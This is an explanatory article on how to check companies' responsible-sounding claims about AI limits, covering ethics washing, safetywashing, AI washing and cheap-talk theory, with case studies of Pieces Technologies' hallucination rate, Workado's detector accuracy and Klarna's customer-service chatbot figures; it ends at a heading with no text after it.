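# Responsible-sounding company statements about AI limits, and how to check them

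## What companies say about the limits of their AI, and why the wording can mislead

Companies that build AI or sell products that use it regularly tell the public where the technology falls short and what they are doing about it. Some of these statements are based on careful testing, but others use the same words about safety and responsibility with little to support them, and the two kinds can look identical to outsiders.

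In one example from May 2024, a senior safety researcher resigned from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, warning that its "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, answered, "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it." Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes both remarks, and in it the plaintiff's lawyers also allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing for one model into a single week.

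A reader may conclude from Altman's reply that he regards the safety work as unfinished and wants the public to know he intends to continue it. He doesn't say how much work remained, who would do it or by when, or what risks ChatGPT's users ran in the meantime. His statement could still have been true if OpenAI had doubled or halved its safety staff the following month.

### Errors that are hard to predict

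Reassurance of this kind is harder to check for AI than for most products because of how it is built. Engineers write ordinary software rule by rule, so a fault usually traces back to something a person wrote. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from enormous quantities of text. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model is good at predicting the next word or word fragment, and further training shapes how it answers requests. Nobody can yet reliably work out from those numbers what the model has learned.

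The model produces correct and invented answers by the same process, often in the same confident tone. Developers call the invented answers hallucinations, meaning output that is false or unsupported but presented as fact. Errors also occur where people would not expect them. A system may work through a difficult proof and then misread a date on a form, and a small change in the wording of a question can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

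A developer therefore has to find the error rate by testing, and a test covers only what the testers thought to include. Suppose a tool errs on two of every hundred questions in a benchmark, a fixed set of questions used to score and compare models. It may err far more often on documents unlike those in the benchmark. Neither the developer nor the deployer, a company that uses the tool in its own business, knows how much more often until someone tests the tool on such documents.

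Companies discuss these errors in several places, each with its own author and audience. A launch post usually includes a passage on safety among the selling points. A system card, which a developer publishes with a model, details tests, risks and known limits for technical readers. Lawyers write the terms of use, which typically include a disclaimer that the product may be wrong or that users should not rely on it. Press officers answer reporters, sometimes within hours of something going wrong, and executives tell investors on earnings calls how much work the AI has taken over. As a result, a company can call the same product dependable on its sales page and unreliable in its terms of use.

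Companies use the language of "responsible AI" in much of what they say about AI's limits. The term is their usual label for principles and practices meant to keep AI safe, fair and accountable. Within this language, their preferred word has shifted towards "safety". Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted 687 uses of "safe" and its variants in OpenAI's web articles of 2024, compared with seven of "ethics".

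### Ethics washing, safetywashing and AI washing

Critics have several names for responsible-sounding language that misleads, all modelled on "greenwashing". The American environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined that word in 1986. The standard example is the cards in hotel rooms that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment, while the hotel saved on laundry. Westerveld objected that the stated reason hid a commercial one, though reusing towels may well have helped the environment.

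Ethics washing means using ethical principles to build a reputation without letting them constrain decisions. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) contains an early scholarly use of the term, which Wagner credited to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge that May. Wagner worried that companies and governments had begun to offer ethics as the easy alternative to binding rules. He proposed six minimum criteria for telling serious commitments from thin ones, including independent outside oversight and a clear statement of what happens when a commitment conflicts with the law.

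The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the term "ethics washing" better known in 2019, after serving on the European Commission's expert group on AI. In his commentary *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he called the group's own guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", though he also called them the best in the world on the subject. According to *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021), Metzinger had the job of drafting "red lines" that AI applications should not cross, and industry representatives had them removed.

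Green also gives the example of Microsoft, which published AI principles and promised not to deploy facial recognition where it would put democratic freedoms at risk. Microsoft then invested in AnyVision, an Israeli company whose facial recognition supported military surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank.

Safetywashing means presenting work as progress on safety when it is not, or exaggerating a commitment to safety. Scholl (2022) proposed the word in *Safetywashing*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, although one commenter recalled hearing it in AI ethics circles in 2018. Scholl's example was a new company that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project would do more harm than good, but admitted to knowing only what was on the company's website.

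In *Beware safety-washing*, Vaintrob (2023) added a list of methods, such as publicising a safety team with little power, or describing work on another virtue, such as politeness, as "safety". In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) later applied the term to benchmarks, asking whether the tests that researchers call safety tests measure safety at all.

AI washing, the oldest of the three terms, means overstating how much a product uses AI or what its AI can do. Some accounts credit the term to the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2019, but the research firm Gartner (2017) used it two years earlier in a press release that compared the practice to greenwashing. Gartner had counted more than 1,000 vendors that described themselves as AI vendors or said they used AI in their products. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission imposed its first civil penalties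 for AI washing, on two investment advisers that had made misleading statements about their use of AI. By 2026 journalists were also applying the term to employers who blamed AI for layoffs that had other causes.

Ethics washing misleads people about the rules a company will follow, safetywashing about how dangerous its AI is, and AI washing about what its product does. Usage is often looser. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) uses "AI washing" for both hiding known failures and publishing an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it. Some claims also belong in two categories. For example, a company that says its medical software almost never invents facts is advertising both a capability and a safety record.

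### Why responsible wording is cheap

Economists have a model for the problem these terms describe. They call a message "cheap talk" when sending it costs the speaker nothing directly, whether or not it is true. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain it through a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. Rayco does not, and starts by thinking the two equally likely. It has a demanding job, which suits an able person, and an undemanding one, which suits a less able person. In the version that matters here, the demanding job pays better and Rayco cannot easily monitor performance, so Sally wants it either way. The payoffs are:

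| | Rayco offers the demanding job | Rayco offers the undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| Sally's ability is high | Sally 2, Rayco 1 | Sally 0, Rayco 0 |
| Sally's ability is low | Sally 2, Rayco 0 | Sally 1, Rayco 3 |

Sally gets 2 from the demanding job in both rows, so she will claim high ability whether or not she has it. Rayco knows this, so it learns nothing even from an honest claim and relies on its starting odds. At those odds, the demanding job is worth 0.5 to Rayco on average and the undemanding one 1.5, so it offers the undemanding one. If Sally really is able, she gets 0 instead of the 2 she would have got from the demanding job, and Rayco gets 0 instead of 1.

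An AI developer that spent a year testing its software and one that spent an afternoon both want to sell to a hospital, and both can write equally easily that they hold their products to rigorous safety standards. The hospital can infer nothing from that sentence, and the careful developer cannot stand out by using stronger wording.

Talk can still be informative. In Farrell and Rabin's simplest example, if Sally is less able, she would be miserable in the demanding job, so she tells the truth and Rayco can believe her. Some statements about AI limits are believable for a similar reason. A vendor whose tool handles only English records has good reason to say so, because a hospital that used it on other records would soon complain and cancel.

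Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that when a speaker wants to seem somewhat better than the truth, messages can still carry some information, but only if they are imprecise. The messages become less precise as the interests of speaker and listener diverge. Farrell and Rabin add that real people seem to lie less than the theory predicts, so a buyer who applied the model strictly would distrust some honest companies.

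The theory's remedy is a message that would be too expensive for a company with nothing behind it to send. For environmental claims, *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) contrasts rebuilding a factory to cut emissions, which is expensive, with publishing a net-zero pledge, which is almost free. For AI, the almost-free kind of message has become even cheaper. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) notes that generative AI can now write a sophisticated account of a firm's AI at almost the same cost whatever the firm can really do. In 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described an alternative it called costly signals, which are statements or actions that carry a penalty for the sender if it backs down. Its examples for AI include investment in testing facilities and continuing verification of systems.

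The more a company stands to lose if a safety statement is false, the more informative the statement is. In US courts, vague wording has so far been the safest for companies. *"Higher standard of safety" is puffery even as to child car seats* (Tushnet, 2026) reports an April 2026 ruling about an infant car seat advertised as meeting a "higher standard of safety". The maker had recalled the seat because an anchor pin in the harness tended to break. The court still dismissed the suit because it considered the wording puffery, meaning sales talk too vague for a buyer to hold the seller to. Tushnet notes that courts have split over Uber's claim of "the safest rides on the road", with some reasoning that a comparison with rivals can be verified.

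Courts have ruled both ways on companies' claims about their AI. *Not Just Copyright Litigation* (National Law Review, 2025) describes a California federal court dismissing an AI-washing case because the statements were forward-looking or puffery. *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports a Delaware ruling that a company can be liable for fraud if it wins investment by presenting its AI as a working product when it is not.

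California has gone further for the largest models. A 2025 law known as SB 53 bars their developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it (Business and Professions Code, section 22757.12). Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million during drafting, according to a California Assembly analysis.

These costs are uncertain, but the gain comes early. A firm that hands customer enquiries to a chatbot saves wages from the first month, while the harm from wrong answers falls partly on customers and surfaces later. A developer that shortens its testing can launch before a rival. Being frank about defects in its main product hurts a company's sales, and Green describes how Google handled that conflict. The two leaders of its Ethical AI team had written, with others, a paper on the limitations and harms of large language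 models, which are central to Google's business. Google tried to make them retract it, saying that they had overlooked recent technical improvements, and later dismissed both leaders. Soon after the attempted retraction, journalists found that Google had told researchers working on sensitive topics to "take great care to strike a positive tone" about its products.

### Ungrounded and insincere

Words ending in "-washing" tend to accuse someone of a motive, and motives are hard to establish. It helps to distinguish insincere claims, which the speaker does not believe, from ungrounded claims, which the speaker lacks the evidence to support. A grounded claim is specific enough to be wrong, rests on evidence about the thing claimed under the conditions in which the AI is used, and can be checked by others.

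Whether a company believes a claim is separate from whether the claim is grounded. A founder who has watched a hundred smooth demonstrations may honestly believe that the product rarely makes mistakes, but the claim is still ungrounded. A marketing department with no interest in the truth may publish an error rate that an outside laboratory measured properly, and that claim is grounded.

A company that writes "We test our assistant rigorously for safety" may be lying. It may also have run only one standard benchmark in a rush to launch, or a cautious lawyer may have removed the real error rate for fear that someone would quote it in court. Or the engineers may have tested at length on clean typed text without realising that customers would send scanned forms. Outsiders would need internal messages to know which of these happened, and those seldom come out without a lawsuit or a leak. But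 anyone can ask what the company tested, on what material and with what result. If the company has no answer, the claim is ungrounded, regardless of intent.

The California law makes a similar distinction. It exempts a false statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity alone is not a defence.

Calling a claim ungrounded is milder than calling it a lie. An ungrounded claim may turn out to be true, and many corporate statements, such as expressions of hope, don't need evidence. Evidence matters when someone will act on the claim, such as a hospital buying software or a regulator deciding to leave a company alone. If a company keeps repeating a claim after learning of evidence against it, an accusation of lying becomes more plausible.

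Four questions focus on what outsiders can establish about a statement, whether it comes from a software start-up, a bank or a maker of the most advanced models. What exactly did the company say, and to whom? What had it measured, or what did it already know, at the time? What did it gain, in wages saved, time or sales, from the decision the statement accompanied? When outsiders checked, did the company produce its evidence, reword the claim, withdraw it, pay a penalty or carry on as before?

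## Pieces Technologies: a hallucination rate of less than 1 in 100,000

A claim about AI errors is easiest to check when it contains a number. Pieces Technologies, a company in the Dallas area, sold hospitals software that read patients' records and drafted summaries of their condition and treatment. It advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced that both rates were "likely inaccurate".

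### From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000

Doctors, nurses and case managers used the summaries to hand over patients and plan discharges, so an invented diagnosis or drug allergy could affect someone's care. Pieces Technologies (2023) announced in August that its software had written more than a million summaries, covering more than 72,000 patients, within seven months of going live. It said the software saved each user between 30 minutes and two hours a shift. It put the severe hallucination rate at less than 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, and said it guaranteed a low rate by contract. For comparison, it cited studies in which up to 10% of patient records contained serious factual errors.

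The rate Pieces advertised later was 100 times lower. The software may have improved that much in a year, and chief executive Ruben Amarasingham said in the 2023 release that the company was "on track" for less than one severe error in a million summaries. A subheading in the release also gave the rate as "<.001", without a unit. That is 1 in 1,000 as a proportion, but 1 in 100,000 if a percent sign is added. Pieces included neither a sample size nor a definition of "severe", so a hospital could not have judged from the release how well either figure was supported.

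Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, up to 5,400 of those would contain a severe hallucination, compared with up to 54 at 1 in 100,000.

The contractual guarantee resembles a costly signal, since a company that breaks a contract can expect to pay for it. But a hospital can enforce it only if it notices when the hallucination rate is too high, and Pieces measured that rate itself.

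### The settlement and the company's objection

In *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), the Texas Attorney General's office said that at least four major Texas hospitals had been sending Pieces their patients' data in real time, and that the company's metrics "may have deceived hospitals" about the accuracy and safety of its products. The office relied on the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024).

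Pieces paid no penalty. It signed a five-year "assurance of voluntary compliance" in which it denied breaking the law. When it advertises a metric, it must either disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the result, or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims. It must also give customers documentation of the data and models behind its products, their intended uses, and known risks to patients. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces must also submit to compliance monitoring and can ask to end the agreement after one year.

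Pieces told Fierce Healthcare that the state's press release was "wholly inconsistent with" the agreement. In The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the company said that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed its stated hallucination rate was accurate. It complained that the agreement does not mention the safety of its products, that nothing showed the public interest had ever been at risk, and that the industry has no common system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by severity.

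Some of this is fair, because Paxton's office announced no error rate, so outsiders can't tell how far off the company's number was. According to Pieces, the investigation consisted of an interview and extensive written documentation of how the company classified hallucinations and calculated its metrics. Healthcare Dive asked the attorney general's office how it had investigated and got no reply. "Likely inaccurate" therefore seems to be a judgement of the company's documentation, and no one has published a recount of the errors.

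The safety objection is weaker. Hospitals care about severe hallucinations because they can hurt patients, and in 2023 Pieces presented its hallucination guarantee as evidence of its "focus on safety". Pieces had to invent its own categories because there was no industry standard, but that also meant hospitals could learn very little from the word "severe" until Pieces defined it.

The low rate was a selling point while Pieces was raising money. About a week before the settlement, it had announced a $25 million funding round that included two health systems, Children's Health and OSF HealthCare. A year later, another Dallas company, Smarter Technologies, bought Pieces and built a new product, SmarterNotes, on its note-writing technology, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas' Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches 'SmarterNotes' Clinical AI Solution*. Smarter Technologies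 (2025) advertised the product as "ensuring every note is accurate". Taken literally, that is a stronger claim than 1 in 100,000, and it includes no number that anyone could question.

### How a hallucination rate becomes small

A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company picked summaries at random and used an "adversarial" AI, a second system that looks for faults in the first one's work, to flag any that might contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviewed the flagged summaries, judged whether the hallucinations were severe, and corrected them. This is a sensible way to find errors without having a physician review every summary, but it leaves open several choices that can each lower the measured error rate.

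The rate depends partly on which errors Pieces counts as "severe". *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study at a 290-bed hospital in Japan, found 19 hallucinations in AI-drafted summaries and rated 10 of them major, meaning that they affected diagnosis or management. Counting only major errors would cut the rate almost in half. Abridge, which also sells AI that writes medical notes, calls an error major if most clinicians would agree that it would harm care if left uncorrected. Pieces had two categories, "critical" and "severe", and a hospital would need the definitions of both to compare the company's rate with another vendor's.

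The screening matters at least as much, because the physician never sees a summary that the AI has passed. *CARE* (2026) tested an automated safety layer for medical summaries on several datasets. The layer flagged 8% to 24% of the sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the known hallucinations. So even a system designed to control missed errors let through between 1 in 20 and 1 in 6 of the known hallucinations. Pieces would have needed to know what share its own screen missed to turn a count of flagged errors into a hallucination rate.

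In 2023 Amarasingham spoke of errors per summary, but the attorney general quoted the later figure as "<1 per 100,000", with no unit, so it is unclear what the 100,000 counts. Hospital summaries in one of the *CARE* datasets were about 17 sentences long. At that length, one error per 100,000 sentences would mean an error in about one summary in 5,900. Pieces says it used random selection, which prevents a company from picking only easy cases, but an average over all patients can still hide a higher rate among the most complicated ones. Pieces also tailored its output to each customer, so a rate pooled across hospitals might not hold at any particular one.

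Finally, a company can count errors before or after someone corrects them. *Hardening The Shell*, by the medical note software maker Tortus, gives the company's own production figures, in which the share of notes free of hallucinations rose from 34% to 86% after automatic correction. The product therefore had hallucinations in 66% of its notes before correction and 14% after. A company could honestly report either figure, but the later one is a better guide to what doctors read, provided that every note goes through the correction step. If a physician corrects only a sample, the rest of the notes reach the wards with their errors.

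These choices can combine to lower the reported rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of every 100,000 summaries contain a hallucination and that 50 of those are severe under the company's definition. The company's AI screens all 100,000 and flags 25 of the 50 severe errors, and the physician recognises and corrects 20 of those. The reported severe rate is 20 in 100,000 if the company counts these errors before correction and zero if it counts afterwards, although 30 severe errors remain in patients' records. Nothing public shows that Pieces counted this way, but its description of the method does not rule it out.

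### How many summaries someone has to check

Even with perfect reviewers and an agreed definition, showing that an error is rarer than 1 in 100,000 takes a very large sample. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, a hospital that checked 100,000 summaries would have about a 37% chance of finding no errors, so finding none would be weak evidence that the rate is lower.

More generally, if each summary has probability *p* of containing a severe error, the chance that *n* independent summaries are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) for small *p*. Statisticians usually rule out values of *p* that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the cut-off falls at about *np* = 3. This gives the "rule of three", which puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 3/*n* after *n* checks with no errors. Bringing that bound down to 1 in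 100,000 takes about 300,000 checks with no errors.

The 2023 claim of 1 in 1,000 needed only about 3,000 clean summaries to support it. Amarasingham's goal of 1 in a million would need 3 million, more than half of all the summaries Pieces had produced by September 2024.

The sample has to be larger still if reviewers find any errors or overlook some. When they catch only a fraction *s* of the severe errors, the bound after a clean check rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*ns*). If they miss half, 300,000 clean checks only show that the rate is below 1 in 50,000.

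| Severe errors found | Checks needed to show a rate under 1 in 100,000, if reviewers catch every error | Checks needed if reviewers miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 949,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 1,260,000 |

Missed errors also make the reported rate too low. A company that checks 500,000 summaries and finds four severe errors can report a rate of 0.8 per 100,000, which is under the limit of 1 per 100,000. If its reviewers missed half of the severe errors, there were eight, and the true rate is 1.6 per 100,000.

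The formula assumes that every error is equally likely to be caught. That is generous when one AI checks another, because both may misread the same abbreviation or ambiguous line in a record. Those errors would be missing from the count however large the sample.

Checking 300,000 summaries by hand would be impractical. Clinical Trials Arena reported on a 2024 study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel, in which a well-trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label one AI-generated summary. At that pace, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 years of full-time work. Checking only for dangerous errors would take much less time, and screening with AI would take even less. Pieces had enough summaries to screen 300,000 of them, so it could have supported its claim if it knew how many errors its screen missed. It could have measured this by,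 for instance, planting known errors in summaries and counting how many the AI flagged. In its statements to the trade press, Pieces gave neither the share of errors its screen missed nor the number of summaries it had checked.

### Workado's 98% accuracy

A case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, shows another way a number can mislead, this time for a much cheaper product. Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a text. From late 2022 until June 2024, it advertised the tool as 98% accurate, and sometimes 98.3%. Unlimited use cost $49 a month.

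According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway built the model behind Workado's tool for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it to detect AI-written academic prose, using research abstracts, half of them written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado told customers that the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays, and that it also worked on text from other AI systems such as Claude and Bard. Workado ran no tests of its own.

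The 98.3% was a real result, but it came from academic text, and most of Workado's customers were checking marketing copy and other everyday writing. The students had also published results for non-academic text. On a mix of human and AI writing of that kind, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The FTC was itself a little imprecise with these figures. When it announced the case in April 2025, it gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But a coin toss would also flag half of all human-written texts as AI. If both of the students' figures came from one test of 100 AI texts and 100 human ones, the model would have caught 53 of the AI texts and correctly cleared about 96 of the human ones. The coin-toss comparison is fair for a marketer who wants to know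 whether a detector would catch AI-written copy. It is less fair as a description of the tool overall, though 74.5% is still far below 98%.

Workado's error was simpler than the problem with Pieces. The students had measured something properly, but Workado advertised their result for a different kind of text, even though the same source had less flattering results. Pieces seems to have tested its own product on real hospital summaries, and the doubt is about how it counted hallucinations. A customer who saw only the percentage would have missed the problem in both cases.

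### What the FTC counts as evidence

US advertising law requires a company to have evidence for a factual claim when it makes the claim. Both the evidence and the duty to have it are called substantiation. The FTC charged that Workado's 98% claim was false or misleading, "or was not substantiated at the time", so it did not have to prove the number wrong. An ungrounded claim can break the law even if it later turns out to be true.

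The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final in August 2025, requires Workado to have and rely on "competent and reliable evidence" each time it makes or repeats a claim about the effectiveness of any AI detector. Qualified people must have produced that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts, and there must be enough of it, recent enough, to support the claim in light of everything else that is known.

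The records Workado must keep under the order include the test data and its source, the steps taken to keep training data out of the tests, and why the test data suits customers' likely use of the product. That last requirement addresses the problem with the 98% claim. Workado must also keep unfavourable evidence, including contrary test results and customer complaints. Enough evidence for a rate of 1 in 100,000 would again mean the 300,000 checks. The FTC order requires Workado to hold proof that matches its claim, while the Texas agreement requires Pieces to explain its metric.

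The public may not see that proof. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its tool to independent testing. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also wanted the company to publish the tool's effectiveness on its website. The FTC refused, saying the order already gave consumers substantial protection. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), an analysis published for public comment that May, had described a duty to post a statement of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such duty, although its definitions still refer to a provision on a "public statement". The FTC told both groups that it was issuing the order without modifications.

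Workado paid nothing for the original claim and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It had to email its subscribers about the settlement. Each violation of the order, which runs for 20 years, can cost it up to $53,088.

### Enforcement in 2026

The FTC has since narrowed its AI enforcement. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, a seller of AI writing tools, saying that the facts alleged in its complaint did not show a violation of the law and that the order burdened innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first step under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for a review of its existing orders. The Rytr complaint was about customers being able to write fake reviews with the tool, not about an accuracy claim, so the decision did not change the substantiation rule.

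The FTC continued to pursue cases about deceptive marketing and resolved one against Growth Cave in January 2026. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) took this as a sign that the agency's attention to AI marketing claims had survived wider changes there. In March, Christopher Mufarrige, the FTC's director of consumer protection, chose AI as one of three subjects for an audience of advertising lawyers (*Remarks for Venable Ad Law Symposium*, 2026). The same month, the FTC announced a proposed order that bars Air AI and its operators from making claims about earnings "without adequate substantiation". The judgment was for $18 million, but the defendants will pay $50,000 because they could not afford the full amount.

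Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, calls the result a "dual approach", in which the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still acts against companies that make false statements about those abilities. The FTC therefore still polices claims like Workado's. The Air AI order, however, applied the substantiation rule to promises about income, a long-standing concern of the agency, so it is weak evidence of how hard the FTC would now press a company over the sample behind an error rate. A regulator can at least compare a number with a test, which isn't possible with the general safety statements in the states' lawsuits against OpenAI.

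## Klarna, Salesforce and Commonwealth Bank: replacing support staff with AI

Pieces and Workado advertised how accurate their AI was. Companies that use AI to answer customers more often advertise how much work it does, and add that service is as good as before. The claim about service is also a claim about the AI's limits, and if it is false, the company saves money while customers get poor answers and waste time. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, gave more figures for such a claim than most companies do, so outsiders can check them against each other.

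### What Klarna announced

Klarna is a bank best known for letting shoppers buy now and pay later. In February 2024 it reported on the first month of a customer service bot built with OpenAI's technology. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reproduces the press release, which included these figures:

| Klarna's figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats | How many the bot finished without a person |
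| The work of 700 full-time agents | How many chats one agent handles in a month |
| Customer satisfaction "on par" with human agents | Whether both were answering the same kinds of question |
| 25% fewer repeat inquiries | Whether customers solved their problems or gave up |
| Under 2 minutes to resolve an errand, compared with 11 before | Whether the 11 minutes are working time or waiting time |
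| $40 million more profit in 2024 | How Klarna arrived at the estimate, with ten months of the year to go |

In the same release, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, the chief executive, asked politicians to consider the effect of AI on society and called for "considerate, informed and steady stewardship". He wrote on X that Klarna had shared the numbers to raise awareness. He also disclosed that outsourcing firms had been supplying Klarna with 3,000 full-time agents on average. He wrote that those firms employed 200,000 people, so in the short term the agents would move to other clients.

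The warning also served as advertising. An OpenAI executive praised Klarna in the release, and OpenAI's *Klarna*, a page for prospective business customers, repeats all the figures in the table.

### What each figure measures

The 2.3 million is a count of conversations, and a conversation can end without an answer. Gergely Orosz, a software engineer and writer, tried the bot that week and described it in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna's AI chatbot* (2024). He spent 15 minutes trying to make it invent something and failed. It replied within 20 seconds, also in Hungarian, using Klarna's documents and details of his purchase, but it passed anything complicated to a person. Orosz thought it could replace the first-line support staff who answer simple, repetitive questions. Klarna's release did not include the number of chats handed over to a person.

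Satisfaction scores depend on what customers ask and on which customers stay long enough to rate the service. Siemiatkowski said in a 2024 interview, *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, that about 30% of customers did not use the bot, most often because they typed "Agent" as their first message. The interviewer was Sequoia Capital, an investment firm that held shares in both Klarna and OpenAI. Many of these customers had used bad chatbots elsewhere and wanted to avoid another. The bot's ratings therefore often left out the customers most likely to score it low.

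The mix of questions can matter even more. Suppose, with invented scores, that customers rate human agents 4.6 out of 5 on average for simple questions and 4.0 for hard ones. Agents whose chats are half simple and half hard would average 4.3. A bot that takes only simple questions and scores 4.3 is then "on par", although human agents score higher on the same questions. Siemiatkowski said in May 2025 that satisfaction depends on the type of task and tends to be higher with a skilled agent when the problem is complex, according to March (2025), in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*.

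Klarna presented the 25% drop in repeat inquiries as a sign that the bot was more accurate. But repeat inquiries also fall when customers give up, or when they phone instead, if Klarna counts only chats. Some of the drop may be due to the manuals that both the bot and its human agents relied on. Klarna had improved them, and Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that the agents' service got better as a result. One month is also a short time for counting customers who come back.

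The best evidence for Klarna's bot came from a bug in early testing. Klarna's rule was that customers should always know when they were talking to AI, but the bug left this unclear in a few thousand chats. Staff read the transcripts and concluded that the bot was doing very well. Customers who don't know they are talking to a machine can't rate it lower for being one, or type "Agent" to ask for a person. Siemiatkowski reported only the staff's conclusion, but Klarna could have compared the ratings in those chats with ratings for human staff who had answered similar questions, which would have dealt with most of the objections above.

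### The arithmetic of 700 agents

Klarna could count the chats from its logs. To convert that count into a number of agents, it had to assume how many chats one agent handles, and it did not publish that assumption.

Klarna's figure of 700 agents can be checked by working backwards. If 700 people handle 2.3 million chats in a month, each handles 3,286. A full-time agent works about 160 hours a month, or 9,600 minutes, which leaves 2.9 minutes per chat. But Klarna said that resolving an errand used to take 11 minutes. At that rate, 2.3 million chats would require 2,635 agents, each handling one chat at a time, which is nearly four times Klarna's number.

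One innocent explanation is that human agents often have several chats open at once, as Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital, so customers wait while the agent deals with someone else. An agent with four chats open could spend 2.9 minutes working on each while each chat takes between 11 and 12 minutes. In that case the 11 minutes are elapsed time. (In the interview he said 14 minutes rather than 11, which would mean nearly five chats at once.) Customers still gain from getting an answer in 2 minutes, but the fall from 11 to 2 can't be used to work out how much labour the bot saved.

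Orosz assumed instead that the 700 meant agents on duty at any moment, which would take 2,100 employees working in three shifts. That is about two-thirds of Klarna's 3,000 agents, and it puts the $40 million saving at about $19,000 per agent a year, which he found plausible. If the bot replaced only 700 people, the saving would be about $57,000 each, which seems high for outsourced chat work.

On the other hand, Klarna wrote "full-time agents", which normally means jobs. In May 2025 it was still outsourcing work to "the few thousand human agents", according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. If the bot had replaced 2,100 of 3,000 agents, about 900 would have been left, unless the total had grown a lot. There is evidence for both readings, which differ by a factor of three.

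| | Chats or errands a month | Agents | Minutes of work available for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot, February 2024, if 700 means full-time jobs | 2.3 million | 700 | 2.9 |
| Bot, February 2024, if 700 means agents on duty at any moment | 2.3 million | 2,100 | 8.8 |
| Chats left to people, if the bot replaced 700 of 3,000 agents | 1.15 million | 2,300 | 19.2 |
| Bot, May 2025 | 1.3 million | 800 | 5.9 |

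The third row uses the ordinary meaning of "full-time agents". The bot took two-thirds of the chats but replaced less than a quarter of the agents, so its chats needed, on average, less than a sixth as much labour each as the rest. The true gap may be smaller, because the remaining agents probably spent some of their time on phone calls, emails and disputed payments. Still, the result fits Orosz's observation that the bot was answering easy questions. It also means that if the 11 minutes are an average over all kinds of chat, Klarna was comparing the bot's easy questions with a mixture of easy and hard ones.

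The last row comes from an interview in *Klarna CEO* (Kantrowitz, 2025). Siemiatkowski said the bot was handling 1.3 million errands a month, which about 800 people used to do. At the 2024 conversion rate, 1.3 million chats would be the work of only 400 people. The errands may have become harder, since the bot had learned new tasks such as explaining why Klarna had refused a customer a service. One errand may also span several chats. Either would explain the gap, but "the work of one agent" would then no longer be the same unit, so the rise from 700 to 800 does not mean that the bot was doing a seventh more work.

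Klarna also told Kantrowitz that the bot covered two-thirds of chats, matched human agents on satisfaction, cut repeat inquiries by 25% and took 2 minutes instead of 11. These are the same figures Klarna gave for the bot's first month, 15 months earlier, although the bot was now supposedly doing harder work. Klarna may have measured again and found no change, or it may have reused the old results.

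### The admission of May 2025

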